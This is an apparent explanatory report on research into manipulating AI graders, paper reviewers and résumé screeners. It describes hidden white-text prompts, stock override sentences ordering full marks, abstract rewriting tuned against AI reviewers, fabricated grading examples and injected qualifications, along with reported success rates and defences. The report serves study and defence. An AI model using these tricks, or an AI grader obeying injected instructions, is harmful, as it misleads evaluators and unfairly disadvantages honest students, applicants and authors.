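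| Teo and colleagues, LLM-Review | 6.88 | 9.30 | 2.42 | 3.12 | 78% |
| *Publish to Perish*, one rejected paper | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 24% |
| *Publish to Perish*, other rejected paper | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

GPT-4o's leniency therefore explains only part of the weak result. Scores could have risen much further than they did, and the maximum score doesn't explain why GPT-4o kept listing weaknesses when the prompt told it not to. Two papers are too few to settle the matter, but the researchers later tested prompts from real papers more extensively and found that they had no effect or a weaker effect than the researchers' own prompts.

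Those stronger hidden prompts generally succeeded on 26 rejected ICLR 2024 papers. The researchers tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, using four reviewing prompts based on a survey of academics. The hidden prompts worked best when tailored to the particular model, which a real author usually can't identify, but they still worked when the researchers didn't assume that the author knew the model.

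How much a higher rating matters also depends on the cut-off. If an editor treats 6 as good enough, a rise from 5 to 6 can change the decision, but a rise from 8 to 10 can't. Lenient AI reviewers already rate many weak papers above such a cut-off. Zhu and colleagues found that, with a cut-off of 5, GPT-5-mini would have let through 479 of 500 papers that ICLR 2023 had rejected, without any hidden prompt.

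### Results on newer models

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026) is the broadest test on 2026 models, covering 12 models and 898 papers from three conferences. The researchers used a manipulated font to hide one instruction at the start of each paper. Except for capitalization, its wording matched the instruction in seven of Lin's 18 preprints, so the test also measures how well a real prompt works.

The researchers looked only at papers that a model had scored below 8 without the prompt. The table shows the results for ICLR 2025. The last column gives the proportion of all papers that the prompt raised to 8 or more, which is the share that scored below 8 multiplied by the share of those that rose.

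| Model | Version from | Below 8 without the prompt | Of these, score rose | Of these, rose to 8 or more | Lifted to 8 or more, as share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
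| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 14.3% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 13.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% | 8.7% |

The prompt raised a smaller share of all papers to at least 8 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite than with GPT-4o-mini. Gemini was far easier to manipulate by the usual measure, which counts only papers that first received a low score. It raised 63.4% of these to at least 8. But there were only about 40 of them, because Gemini had given 86% of the sample at least 8 before any manipulation, even though ICLR had rejected about a quarter of the sample.

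OpenAI's models became much more resistant between 2024 and 2026. On papers from NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference, the prompt raised 96% of GPT-4o-mini's low scores but only 13% of GPT-5.4's. Google's models showed no such improvement on the same papers. The rate was 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released almost a year later, so an evaluator can't assume that a newer model is safer.

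Some of the small effects may be due to chance, because the comparison includes only papers that scored low the first time, and a few of those would probably score higher in any second review. The researchers chose settings that reduce random variation, but a commercial model's answers can still vary under these settings. GPT-5.4 listed fewer negative points for 34% of its low-scoring ICLR 2025 papers when the hidden prompt was present, but a second review without the prompt would also list fewer for some papers.

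The prompt's effect also depended on the papers being reviewed. It raised 96% of GPT-4o-mini's low scores at NeurIPS 2022 and 92% at ICLR 2023, but only 26% at ICLR 2025. The rating scale can't explain the drop between the two ICLR tests, because both used the same one. A result from one conference may therefore not hold at another, let alone at a medical or history journal.

The newest versions in this test date from spring 2026, and many of the 12 models are small and cheap. A reviewer with a paid subscription could be using a stronger model that reacts differently.

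### How the wording changes the result

GPT-5-mini was tested in three of these experiments, with very different results. In Keuper's test, its acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100%. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the hidden instruction raised only 14% of its low scores for ICLR 2025. The broad instructions that Zhu and colleagues hid had only a modest effect, even though they tried four positions in the paper and up to nine repetitions. Their more effective prompts asked for the top rating or a single weakness.

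Keuper's statement was a request for high scores, so it was closer to Zhu's more effective prompts. It also came before the paper, where the model could have treated it as part of the reviewer's message. Keuper counted a change from 5 to 6 as a move to acceptance, while the strictest measure in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* required at least an 8. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, but the experiments changed several things at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

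In a more controlled comparison, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* separately varied the position, number of repetitions and wording of the hidden instruction on one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the instruction did not reliably make it more effective. The instruction raised 91% of low scores at the most effective position, compared with about three quarters at the start of the paper. Wording mattered most, and the strongest wording determined nearly every result.

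All these figures apply only when the instruction reaches the model. Software that reads only an image of the page would not pick up the white or one-point type that real authors have used, so the success rate in practice would be lower.

### The reviewer's own request

The reviewing prompt itself can change a paper's score as much as a hidden prompt does. Zhu and colleagues tested three versions of the reviewing prompt on GPT-5-mini, without any hidden prompts. The standard version supplied a reference paper for each possible rating, a second left these papers out, and a third asked the model to be a tough evaluator.

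| Version of the reviewing prompt | Papers rated 3 | Papers rated 5 | Papers rated 6 | Papers rated 8 | Average, calculated from the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference papers supplied | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Tough evaluator | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

The difference between the most lenient version and the strictest is about 1.5 points, more than half the rise that Ye and colleagues achieved with hidden text. An author can't choose the version and normally doesn't know which one a reviewer used.

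A stricter reviewing prompt may make scores more informative, but it also leaves more room for a hidden prompt to raise them. With the strict prompt, 93% of papers scored 6 or less, so a successful hidden prompt could have raised almost any paper's score by two points or more. With the lenient prompt, two thirds of the papers already scored 8.

A strict reviewing prompt could still help if it made the model ignore hidden prompts, but the evidence is mixed. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. However, Lin's published example is a single conversation with Gemini, and when a reviewer asks only for criticism, there may be no rating for the hidden prompt to raise. Keuper's reviewing prompt described a highly selective conference and asked for a rating, but four of the ten models still accepted every paper.

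A simulation of medical peer review in JAMA Network Open had results consistent with Keuper's. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, hidden instructions raised the quality scores from three AI systems, and in some conditions the systems went from recommending acceptance for no papers to recommending it for nearly all of them. More demanding reviewing prompts did not consistently prevent this. The systems also became worse at identifying scientific flaws when the hidden text was present, so an editor who ignored the score and read only the comments could still have been misled.

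## Raising a score without instructing the model

A submitter can also raise a score with text that contains no command. An author can reword a paper to make its results sound stronger, and a job applicant can add a qualification they don't have. In both cases, the AI grader follows the evaluator's instructions but still gives an undeserved score. Security researchers call it data injection when someone adds false or copied content for this purpose.

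### Nonsense that earned high marks

Automated essay scoring had this weakness long before ChatGPT. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program called BABEL, short for Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator. The user typed up to three keywords, and BABEL produced an essay of long words and grammatical sentences that meant nothing. Commercial essay scorers gave these essays high marks.

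Scorers of that period measured features that tend to go with good essays, such as a varied vocabulary, and BABEL produced text that had these features but no argument. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes other tricks that worked on early scorers, such as repeating whole paragraphs or inserting phrases like "on the other hand". Later scorers had the same weakness, even though they used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In one test the paper cites, pasting in a second copy of the answer raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6.

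Walsh and Ivan repeated that test on a newer scorer that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It gives scores from 1 to 5 to short answers about how to handle situations such as a dispute in a group project. Duplicating the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average by 0.17.

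Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which developed the scorer. The scorer's design may matter as much as its language model. The model identifies particular features, such as signs of collaboration, and a separate formula calculates the score from them. An evaluator who asks a chatbot directly for a mark may not get the same protection.

### Rewriting only the abstract

Plausible scientific prose sways a model more than padding does. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract of each paper, about 3.5% of the text. A language model wrote several new versions, an AI reviewer rated them, and the software kept the highest-rated one and repeated the process. This took about five minutes and cost about a dollar for a typical conference paper.

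Three strategies were tested. "Meaning-preserving" changed the wording but not the content, "rewriting" wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and "overclaiming" strengthened the claims, possibly beyond what the results supported. Rewriting worked best on its own.

The main results come from 80 rejected conference papers, 40 written by people and 40 by AI systems for a conference that allows AI-generated work. The same model, using the same prompt, reviewed each paper eight times with the old abstract and eight times with the new one. An attack counted as successful if the average rating rose and a statistical test showed that such a clear rise would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

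With the best of the three strategies for each paper, about 38% of attacks succeeded. Successful attacks raised the rating by an average of 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 points with GPT-5.4 Mini. If ratings stayed level on the papers where the attack failed, the average rise across all papers would be roughly half a point with Gemini and a third of a point with GPT.

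Chance alone can't explain the 38%. An abstract that made no difference would pass the test at most 5% of the time, so three tries would produce a success for at most 15% of papers. The study also reports that the average rating rose by some amount for more than 60% of papers. This is much weaker evidence, because a second set of eight reviews would have a higher average about half the time even if the abstract hadn't changed.

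The attack succeeded on more than 50% of the papers the AI reviewer had originally rated below 4, compared with less than 30% of those rated between 4 and 7. Some of this gap may be due to luck, since low-scoring papers tend to score higher when reviewed again, although averaging eight reviews reduces this effect.

An author doesn't need to know which system a reviewer uses, because abstracts developed for one model or reviewing prompt also worked on others, though less often. Spending more may also help. The attack failed on one paper at the normal budget, but raised its rating by about a point and a half when the researchers spent about 17 times as much.

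The attack was less effective on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*. Rewriting succeeded for four of them (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT, and about one success would be expected by chance with the statistical test used. These papers were roughly twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract made up a smaller part of the text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could lead editors to accept papers they would otherwise have rejected, but they did not test this with editors. They also assumed that human readers would consider the old and new versions equally good. Two of their results make this assumption more plausible. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, although the experiments were unchanged, and a separate language model rated the new abstracts no more fluent than the old ones.

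### The wording that AI reviewers reward

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested which kinds of rewording change AI reviewers' ratings. They had two language models rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, changing one feature of the writing at a time. The models produced one version with more of each feature and one with less, and were told to preserve the methods and findings. Five AI reviewers then rated the papers. The table shows the average change from the original rating on a 10-point scale.

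| Feature of the writing | Version with more | Version with less |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on comparisons and patterns in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence of claims, including novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

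Long words like BABEL's would have barely raised a paper's score with these AI reviewers, which responded mostly to how the paper presented its evidence and how confidently it made its claims. Cautious claims lowered scores more than bold claims raised them, so an author who accurately describes the limits of a finding may get a lower score.

The averages hide large differences between reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 often lowered its rating after a rewrite, even one meant to make the paper sound stronger. A stricter reviewing prompt, with an instruction not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, lowered ratings by an average of 1.36 points but did not consistently make the models less sensitive to the rewording.

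Very low ratings tended to rise even when the rewrite made a paper's claims more cautious, and very high ratings tended to fall even when the claims became bolder. This supports the suspicion that luck was part of the reason rewriting the abstract succeeded more often on rejected papers.

A single automated rewrite of the whole paper can also raise ratings. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 60 papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite them, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of prompts and models. One of the four prompts told the model to "jailbreak" the AI reviewer (get around its safeguards), so the average doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

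### Length, tone and authority

Other researchers test AI graders by asking them to choose between two answers, then changing something unrelated to quality. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that length biased all five of the 2026 language models it tested. Emotional tone and signs of authority also affected their choices. This matters for contracts too, because a supplier could falsely claim legal backing for a clause. The best-known bias of earlier AI graders, favouring an answer because of its position, had almost disappeared.

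Length doesn't affect every model the same way, though. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models preferred answers padded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually chose the longer one, as they should. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 models, but used only one set of questions and warned against generalising. AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) preferred papers written by language models, which were shorter than the human-written ones. Padding is therefore an unreliable way to raise a score, and an evaluator has to test the particular model it uses for length bias.

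Sensitivity to style can also harm people who aren't trying to manipulate their scores. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave essays lower marks for informal or non-native phrasing. They did not mark down mathematics answers for such phrasing, but they gave nearly all of those answers close to full marks, so the test had little chance of revealing a penalty.

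### Qualifications that only the software sees

Some job applicants already use data injection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, covering 2019 to 2025. Their detector found hidden injections in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. Data injections made up 90.5% of the cases in one of the two résumé collections and 95.7% in the other. Most were hidden lists of skills, and others were work experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement.

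The detector first looked for text that a person would probably not see, such as tiny text or text that matched the background. GPT-5 then judged whether each passage was an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that 86.1% of the flagged résumés contained an injection. If that rate applies to both collections, about 1,750 of the 2,030 cases were genuine.

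Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe 1% as a conservative lower bound, because the detector may have missed some cases. They inspected 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged, and found no hidden injections. But finding none in 100 is compatible with injections in up to about 3% of such résumés, three times the rate they detected.

The method only looks for hidden text, so it can't catch a false claim in visible text. The researchers also didn't contact the applicants, so they couldn't check whether they had the skills listed in the hidden text.

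Applicants were hiding text before AI screening became common, probably to get past keyword searches. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés until 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect it fell because applicants became more worried about being caught.

The study did not measure whether the injections helped anyone get an interview or a job. Zhang and colleagues suggest that data injection may be more reliable than instructions because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A hidden skill fits one of these fields, but a hidden "Hire Me" does not. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites this explanation as a finding, though the study offers it only as a hypothesis. *ResumeShield* also describes experiments in which injected self-promotion improved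 a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

An applicant may not need to hide anything if the rubric rewards a simple statement. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade application essays with a rubric modelled on the real admissions rubric. The rubric based leadership potential on whether applicants mentioned a specific future leadership role and how much detail they gave about the role and their plans for getting it. An applicant with no such plans could easily make some up.

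### Where editing ends and manipulation begins

Much of this is arguably ordinary good writing. Authors have always polished their abstracts, and a clearer paper deserves a better presentation score. Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make a paper more readable, but note that their rewrites added no experiments and that no person checked them. Conferences also encourage authors to revise with AI. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the International Conference on Machine Learning introduced a tool in 2026 that gives authors AI feedback before the submission deadline.

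Invented results and qualifications are dishonest whether or not an AI system reads them. White text is also hard to defend, because it shows that the submitter wanted software to read something that people would not. But an abstract reworded without changing its meaning is accurate and visible to everyone. The only difference from ordinary editing is that the author chose the wording because a model rated it higher. The paper contains no record of that choice, so a conference could hardly enforce a rule against it.

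Human graders may be swayed by style too. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.71) between length and human scores in one collection of student essays, while the AI grader's scores depended less on length. In another collection, the AI grader was somewhat more sensitive to length than the human graders. Longer essays are often better, so these correlations don't prove that the human or AI graders were biased. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate both versions of an abstract, so their study can't show that human reviewers would have resisted the rewording.

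Baumann and colleagues argue that AI bias is more dangerous than human bias because different models tend to share it, whereas the biases of several human reviewers partly cancel out. In their data, AI ratings correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human ratings. The abstract-rewriting attack also typically used 120 trial reviews per paper, which no human reviewer would agree to provide.

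A filter that looks for instructions can't solve this problem, because the text contains none. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, including 100 with confirmed injections, most of which contained no commands. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but only because it flagged nearly every résumé. Comparing the page with its text layer can reveal a hidden list of skills, but not a reworded abstract or a false degree in normal type. The employer has to ask the university to catch the false degree.

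## Student answers that instruct the AI grader

A student usually has less opportunity to manipulate an AI grader than a researcher has to manipulate an AI paper reviewer. The student submits an answer once, gets back only a score, and doesn't know which model does the grading or what the rubric says. A researcher can try dozens of abstracts on a stand-in model before submitting, while a student who first sees the question in an exam can't prepare anything that fits it.

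However, the student can memorise a short instruction that fits any question in any subject, such as an order to award full marks. The student may not even need to hide it. If nobody reads the answer before the mark is recorded, ordinary type is no riskier than white text.

The limits are looser for homework. The student knows the question and can paste an answer into a chatbot, ask for a mark and try several wordings. Where a course allows repeated submissions, each score shows whether the last attempt worked. The rubric may be public too, as it is for Estonia's national exams.

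### Three attacks on five graders

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) at Michigan State University designed the experiment in *Important You should give me full credits!* around the limits a student usually faces. It used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five models graded the answers on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. The prompt gave the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the rubric, in that order.

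The researchers compared three kinds of attack, none of which depended on the question. The simplest was a direct override, a short instruction written by hand. Its five versions claimed the rubric had changed, declared any answer correct, replaced the question with a trivial one, demanded full marks, or told the grader to act as a lenient teacher.

For the second attack, another language model wrote an instruction for the grader, tested it on practice answers to other questions and revised it based on the scores. This took more access to the grader than a student with a single submission has, although a student could practise on a different grader.

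In the third attack, the researchers put 32 fabricated grading examples before the student's answer, with no order to the grader. Each example awarded full marks regardless of the quality of the work. In one, a blank answer to a question about a type of neural network earned detailed praise for its accuracy. The attack imitates the legitimate technique of giving an AI examples, such as the reference papers that Zhu and colleagues gave their AI reviewer.

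On average, 56.9% of the attacks raised the score. This is the unweighted average of 60 success rates, one for each combination of model, attack and subject, and those rates vary widely. The table shows the range across the four subjects for the direct override.

| Grader | Answers whose score rose | Average change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | +40% to +83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% to 91% | +20% to +76% |
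| GPT-5-mini | 64% to 99% | +12% to +43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% to 92% | +11% to +34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% to 9% | −7% to +2% |

When Claude was the grader, an attempt to cheat could lower the student's marks. The direct override lowered its scores for earth science answers by an average of 6.5% of the scale. The automatically refined text lowered its chemistry scores by 7.5% and raised none of them.

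The refined text was generally less effective than the handwritten orders. Li, Filippov and colleagues think the attacking model had too little to learn from because it received only a score, with no explanation of why an attempt had failed. If they are right, a grading system that also returns comments would help an attacker more.

Claude was far more vulnerable to the fabricated examples, which raised its scores for 20% of chemistry answers, 44% of earth science answers, 53% of answers about artificial intelligence and 72% of essays. The examples contain no orders, so they can still sway a model that has learned to refuse orders from a document. The researchers rate this as the strongest of the three attacks overall, although Llama was more susceptible to direct orders. However, thirty-two invented examples in front of a two-sentence answer would be obvious to anyone who opened it, and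 they might not fit in an answer box with a character limit.

### When a score rises by chance

The study uses two measures. Suppose that s is the score for the original answer, s′ the score for the same answer with the attack added, M the length of the scale, and N the number of attacks:

attack success rate = (number of answers with s′ > s) / N

average score improvement = (1/N) × Σ (s′ − s) / M

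The success rate counts any rise in score, however small. But an AI grader can give the same answer different scores if it grades it more than once, particularly at the models' default settings, which the researchers used.

Suppose a grader gives each of 100 borderline answers 1 or 2 points with equal probability, then grades them all again after someone adds a sentence that has no effect. About 25 scores will rise, 25 will fall and 50 will stay the same. If every increase counts as a success, the sentence has an attack success rate of 25%, although the average score improvement is zero. Averaging five gradings before making the comparison would make the success rate even more misleading, because ties would be rarer and about 38 of the 100 answers would appear to improve.

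Li, Filippov and colleagues graded each answer five times, averaged the results, and tested whether the average score improvement was larger than chance would explain. These steps guard against chance effects in the average improvement, but not in the number of scores that rose. Their results table doesn't include a second grading without an attack, which would have shown how many scores rise anyway.

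GPT-5-mini's results for the automatically refined text show why such a row would be useful. On the questions about artificial intelligence, 28.8% of scores rose, but the average improvement was 3.0% of the scale, which could be due to chance (p = 0.096). If scores moved in whole points, each rise was at least a third of the 0-to-3 scale, and the rises alone would have lifted the average by at least 9.6% of the scale. In that case, other answers must have lost marks.

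Random variation is one explanation, but the attack may also have helped some answers and harmed others. This is plausible because the graders seem to have been fairly consistent. The scores of ordinary answers changed by less than 1% when the researchers added warnings about manipulation to the grading prompt.

Chance can't explain the largest effects, such as Llama raising the score of every answer under the direct override. That 100% rate also means no answer in the calculation already had full marks, so the rates may describe only answers with room to improve. The overall rate of 56.9% probably includes some increases that would have happened anyway, but the instructions must have caused most of them.

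### One sentence in a school-leaving essay

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams to computers, starting with the ninth-grade exam in 2027. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether language models could help mark the essays, using texts from a 2024 national trial. The study also included a small test of prompt injection on 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays.

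The rubric has nine criteria, from argumentation to punctuation, each worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 27. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate prompt. The researchers added one sentence to the end of each essay, telling the model to ignore its grading instructions and award the maximum.

The essays gained an average of 6.43 points, or about 24% of the scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points. All 100 scores rose, which is much stronger evidence than a success rate alone because ordinary variation would have lowered some of them. The average gain was more than twice the usual gap between GPT-4.1 and the human markers, which was 2.94 points for ninth-grade essays.

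Without any attack, GPT-4.1 gave the ninth-grade essays in the trial an average of about 17.8 points. If the 100 essays were typical, they could have gained at most 9.2 points on average, and the sentence added about 70% of that. Judging each criterion separately evidently didn't protect the total, because all nine prompts contained the same sentence.

Karjus and colleagues stress that this was not a systematic analysis. They tested one sentence on one model, using a prompt with no protection against injected instructions. The official exam also gives more weight to content than to spelling, so the effect on a final grade could be larger or smaller than 24%. No student received a mark this way. Two people had marked each trial essay, and a person reading about 200 words would almost certainly notice an instruction to the grader at the end.

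A student working at home can impress an AI grader more easily by having a chatbot write the essay. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam and then grade them with the same rubric. It gave 19 of them full marks, and all 20 averaged 26.95, compared with 18.2 for the students' own essays. In a supervised exam without internet access, the student can't use a chatbot but can still type a memorised instruction to the grader.

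### Why success rates differ between studies

*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fairly small open models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. One attack added a string of 20 tokens, which software had optimised using the grader's internal calculations. Students have no access to those calculations in a commercial model. The attack succeeded in 15% to 28% of attempts on average, depending on the set of questions.

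A simple request to play a role in which the answer counts as correct did better, with average success rates of 38% to 49%. It worked almost every time on one instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5, but in at most 8% of attempts on a smaller version without that training. This fits Keuper's suspicion, from his tests on research papers, that a model's tendency to follow instructions makes it easy to manipulate.

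These averages overstate what a student could achieve, because the researchers put the request at the end of the grading prompt. A student controls only the answer, which has the evaluator's text around it. In a separate test of position, apparently on Llama 3.1 alone, the request succeeded in 49% of attempts when it was at the end of the prompt and in 15% to 30% when it was next to the student's answer.

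Two other design choices make the results hard to apply to a classroom. Only one of the five question sets contained answers from real students, and language models wrote the answers in the rest. An attack counted as successful if the grader's reply contained the intended verdict, so the successes may include wrong answers that the grader would have accepted without any attack.

The study also looked at how much an attack lowers the grader's overall accuracy, since a drop might alert the evaluator. Its attacks lowered accuracy less when they also made the grader mark some correct answers as incorrect. An individual student has no need to lower a classmate's mark, because one altered score hardly changes the grader's accuracy across a whole course.

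In programming assignments, students can put instructions to the grader in comments, which are meant for human readers and ignored by the computer when it runs the code. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) collected about 25,000 incorrect student programs, added manipulations and had six models grade them out of 100. Giving the grader a lenient role worked best. It succeeded for 88% of programs on average, ranging from 58% with the small model Gemma 3 to 97.5% with GPT-4.1 mini.

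This study counted an attack as successful only if it raised the score by more than 15%. That threshold excludes small fluctuations, but the researchers measured the rise from the correct score under the rubric, not from the same model's score before the attack. A lenient grader could therefore exceed the threshold without any manipulation. In the Estonian trial, GPT-4.1 scored untampered twelfth-grade essays an average of 4.68 points higher than the human markers did, about 17% of the scale.

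Not every manipulation helped, and false claims that the program had passed its tests reduced Llama 3.2's scores by about 24 points on average. An instructor can also check such claims directly, since the manipulations were designed not to change what a program does. Correct results accounted for 60 of the 100 marks, and automatic tests can measure those without a language model.

### Warnings and guards

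Li, Filippov and colleagues tested two defences that an evaluator can add without retraining the grader. The first was a warning in the grading prompt. One version marked the student's answer as untrusted text, another listed common tricks to ignore, a third restated the official rubric after the answer, and a fourth combined all three. The second defence was a guard that screened each answer before grading. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

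| Grader | Defence | Direct override | Automatically refined text | Fabricated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Warning | 54% | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guard | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Warning | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Guard | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Warning | 3% | 4% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Guard | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | Warning | 23% | 26% | 84% |
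| Qwen3 4B | Guard | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warning | 95% | 20% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Guard | 7% | 11% | 18% |

With warnings, the average success rate across the three attacks remained above 30% for every model except Claude. Against GPT-5-mini, the refined text succeeded more often with warnings (41%) than without them on essays (28%) or on questions about artificial intelligence (29%). This is another reason to doubt that the success rate measures only the effect of the attack.

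The position of a warning may matter. The researchers examined attention in Qwen3 4B, meaning the weight the model gives to each part of the prompt as it writes. A warning placed before the student's answer reduced attention to an injected order by 54.5%, while two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. But the warnings also differed in content, and less attention to the order doesn't guarantee a fairer score.

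The guard in the table, PIGuard, found 94% of direct overrides, 88% of the refined texts and 78% of the fabricated examples. A second guard, OSS-Guard, found 96% of direct overrides but only 6.5% of the refined texts and 3.3% of the fabricated examples. An evaluator who tested OSS-Guard only on direct overrides would have missed this weakness.

Even PIGuard's results depend on a score that a real grading system wouldn't have. Whenever PIGuard flagged an attack, the researchers gave the answer the score it had received before they added the attack. In practice, someone has to remove the suspicious text and grade the answer again, or mark it by hand.

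False alarms will also make up a larger share of alarms in a real class than in the direct-override test, where about half of the answers contained an attack. PIGuard wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% of the harmless answers in that test. If only 10 in 1,000 students tried a direct override, it would flag about nine of them and four honest students. Almost a third of the alarms would be false, so an alarm alone isn't enough to accuse anyone of cheating.

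The grader's explanation can also provide a clue. After successful attacks, the explanations often mentioned following an updated instruction, and the researchers used a second guard to search for such phrases. Failed attacks are harder to notice. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that models that resisted an injection almost never mentioned it. A teacher who sees a normal mark and explanation therefore can't tell whether the student tried to interfere.

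### Exam conditions and grading products

Handwritten exams prevent attacks that depend on a computer file, such as white text, invisible characters and altered fonts. A student can still write an instruction to the AI grader by hand, and software that converts handwriting into text may pass it on, but the instruction remains visible on the page under the student's name.

Supervised exams on a computer rule out less. If the software accepts only typed text and blocks pasting, a student can't easily add 32 fabricated examples or an optimised string of random tokens, but can still type a sentence like the one in the Estonian test in a few seconds. The main protection against such a sentence is a person who reads the answer. Students are deterred mainly because the sentence stays in the file as evidence.

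Students can most easily slip instructions to an AI grader into unsupervised work submitted through an online platform, especially if the teacher reads only the grader's output. In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani, Franzoni and colleagues (2025) studied popular language models in exam assessment and warn that teachers can easily miss such manipulation.

None of these experiments measures how vulnerable commercial grading products are. Companies already sell such products to teachers. American University in Cairo's *The Dangers of using AI to Grade* quotes GPTZero's promise of "fairer and more thorough feedback" and CoGrader's promise of objective grading. Neither product appears to have a published prompt-injection test. The closest evidence is a single demonstration by Li, Zhou and colleagues, who changed a verdict on the public ChatGPT website in August 2025. A grading product may have guards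 and warnings that the website lacks, or it may send the answer to a similar model with a short prompt.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also released newer models than those in the Michigan State study, and a school may not know which model its software uses or when the supplier replaces it. A test of last year's model is therefore weak evidence of how the next exam will be graded.

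## Contracts written by the other side

A contract review tool answers questions about a draft, compares the draft's clauses with the terms a company accepts, and proposes changes. WashU Law describes tools that also extract dates, parties and obligations. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) lists drafting and negotiation among the uses of such systems.

Whether a contract is acceptable depends on the company as well as the contract, because a cautious buyer's policy may forbid a clause that another company routinely accepts. One exercise in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, pairs each of 50 contracts with one of four company policies. The system must return an overall verdict, a list of violations and a list of clauses too ambiguous to judge.

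These tools make mistakes even when nobody interferes. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 kinds of legal risk and found them much less accurate on uncommon or long clauses. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 11 AI systems and 3,282 reviews. LegalOn's article in Artificial Lawyer, *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026), reports that general-purpose models often found the right topic but missed the legal standard. LegalOn sells a competing product, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

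In these cases, the counterparty submits the document. An author or student wants a higher score, but a supplier may only want the buyer to miss one clause. If the buyer's tool wrongly reports that a contract doesn't renew automatically, the buyer won't ask to remove the renewal clause. The supplier can also learn from negotiation, because each set of changes the buyer proposes shows which clauses the buyer noticed.

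### Orders, false claims and harmless requests

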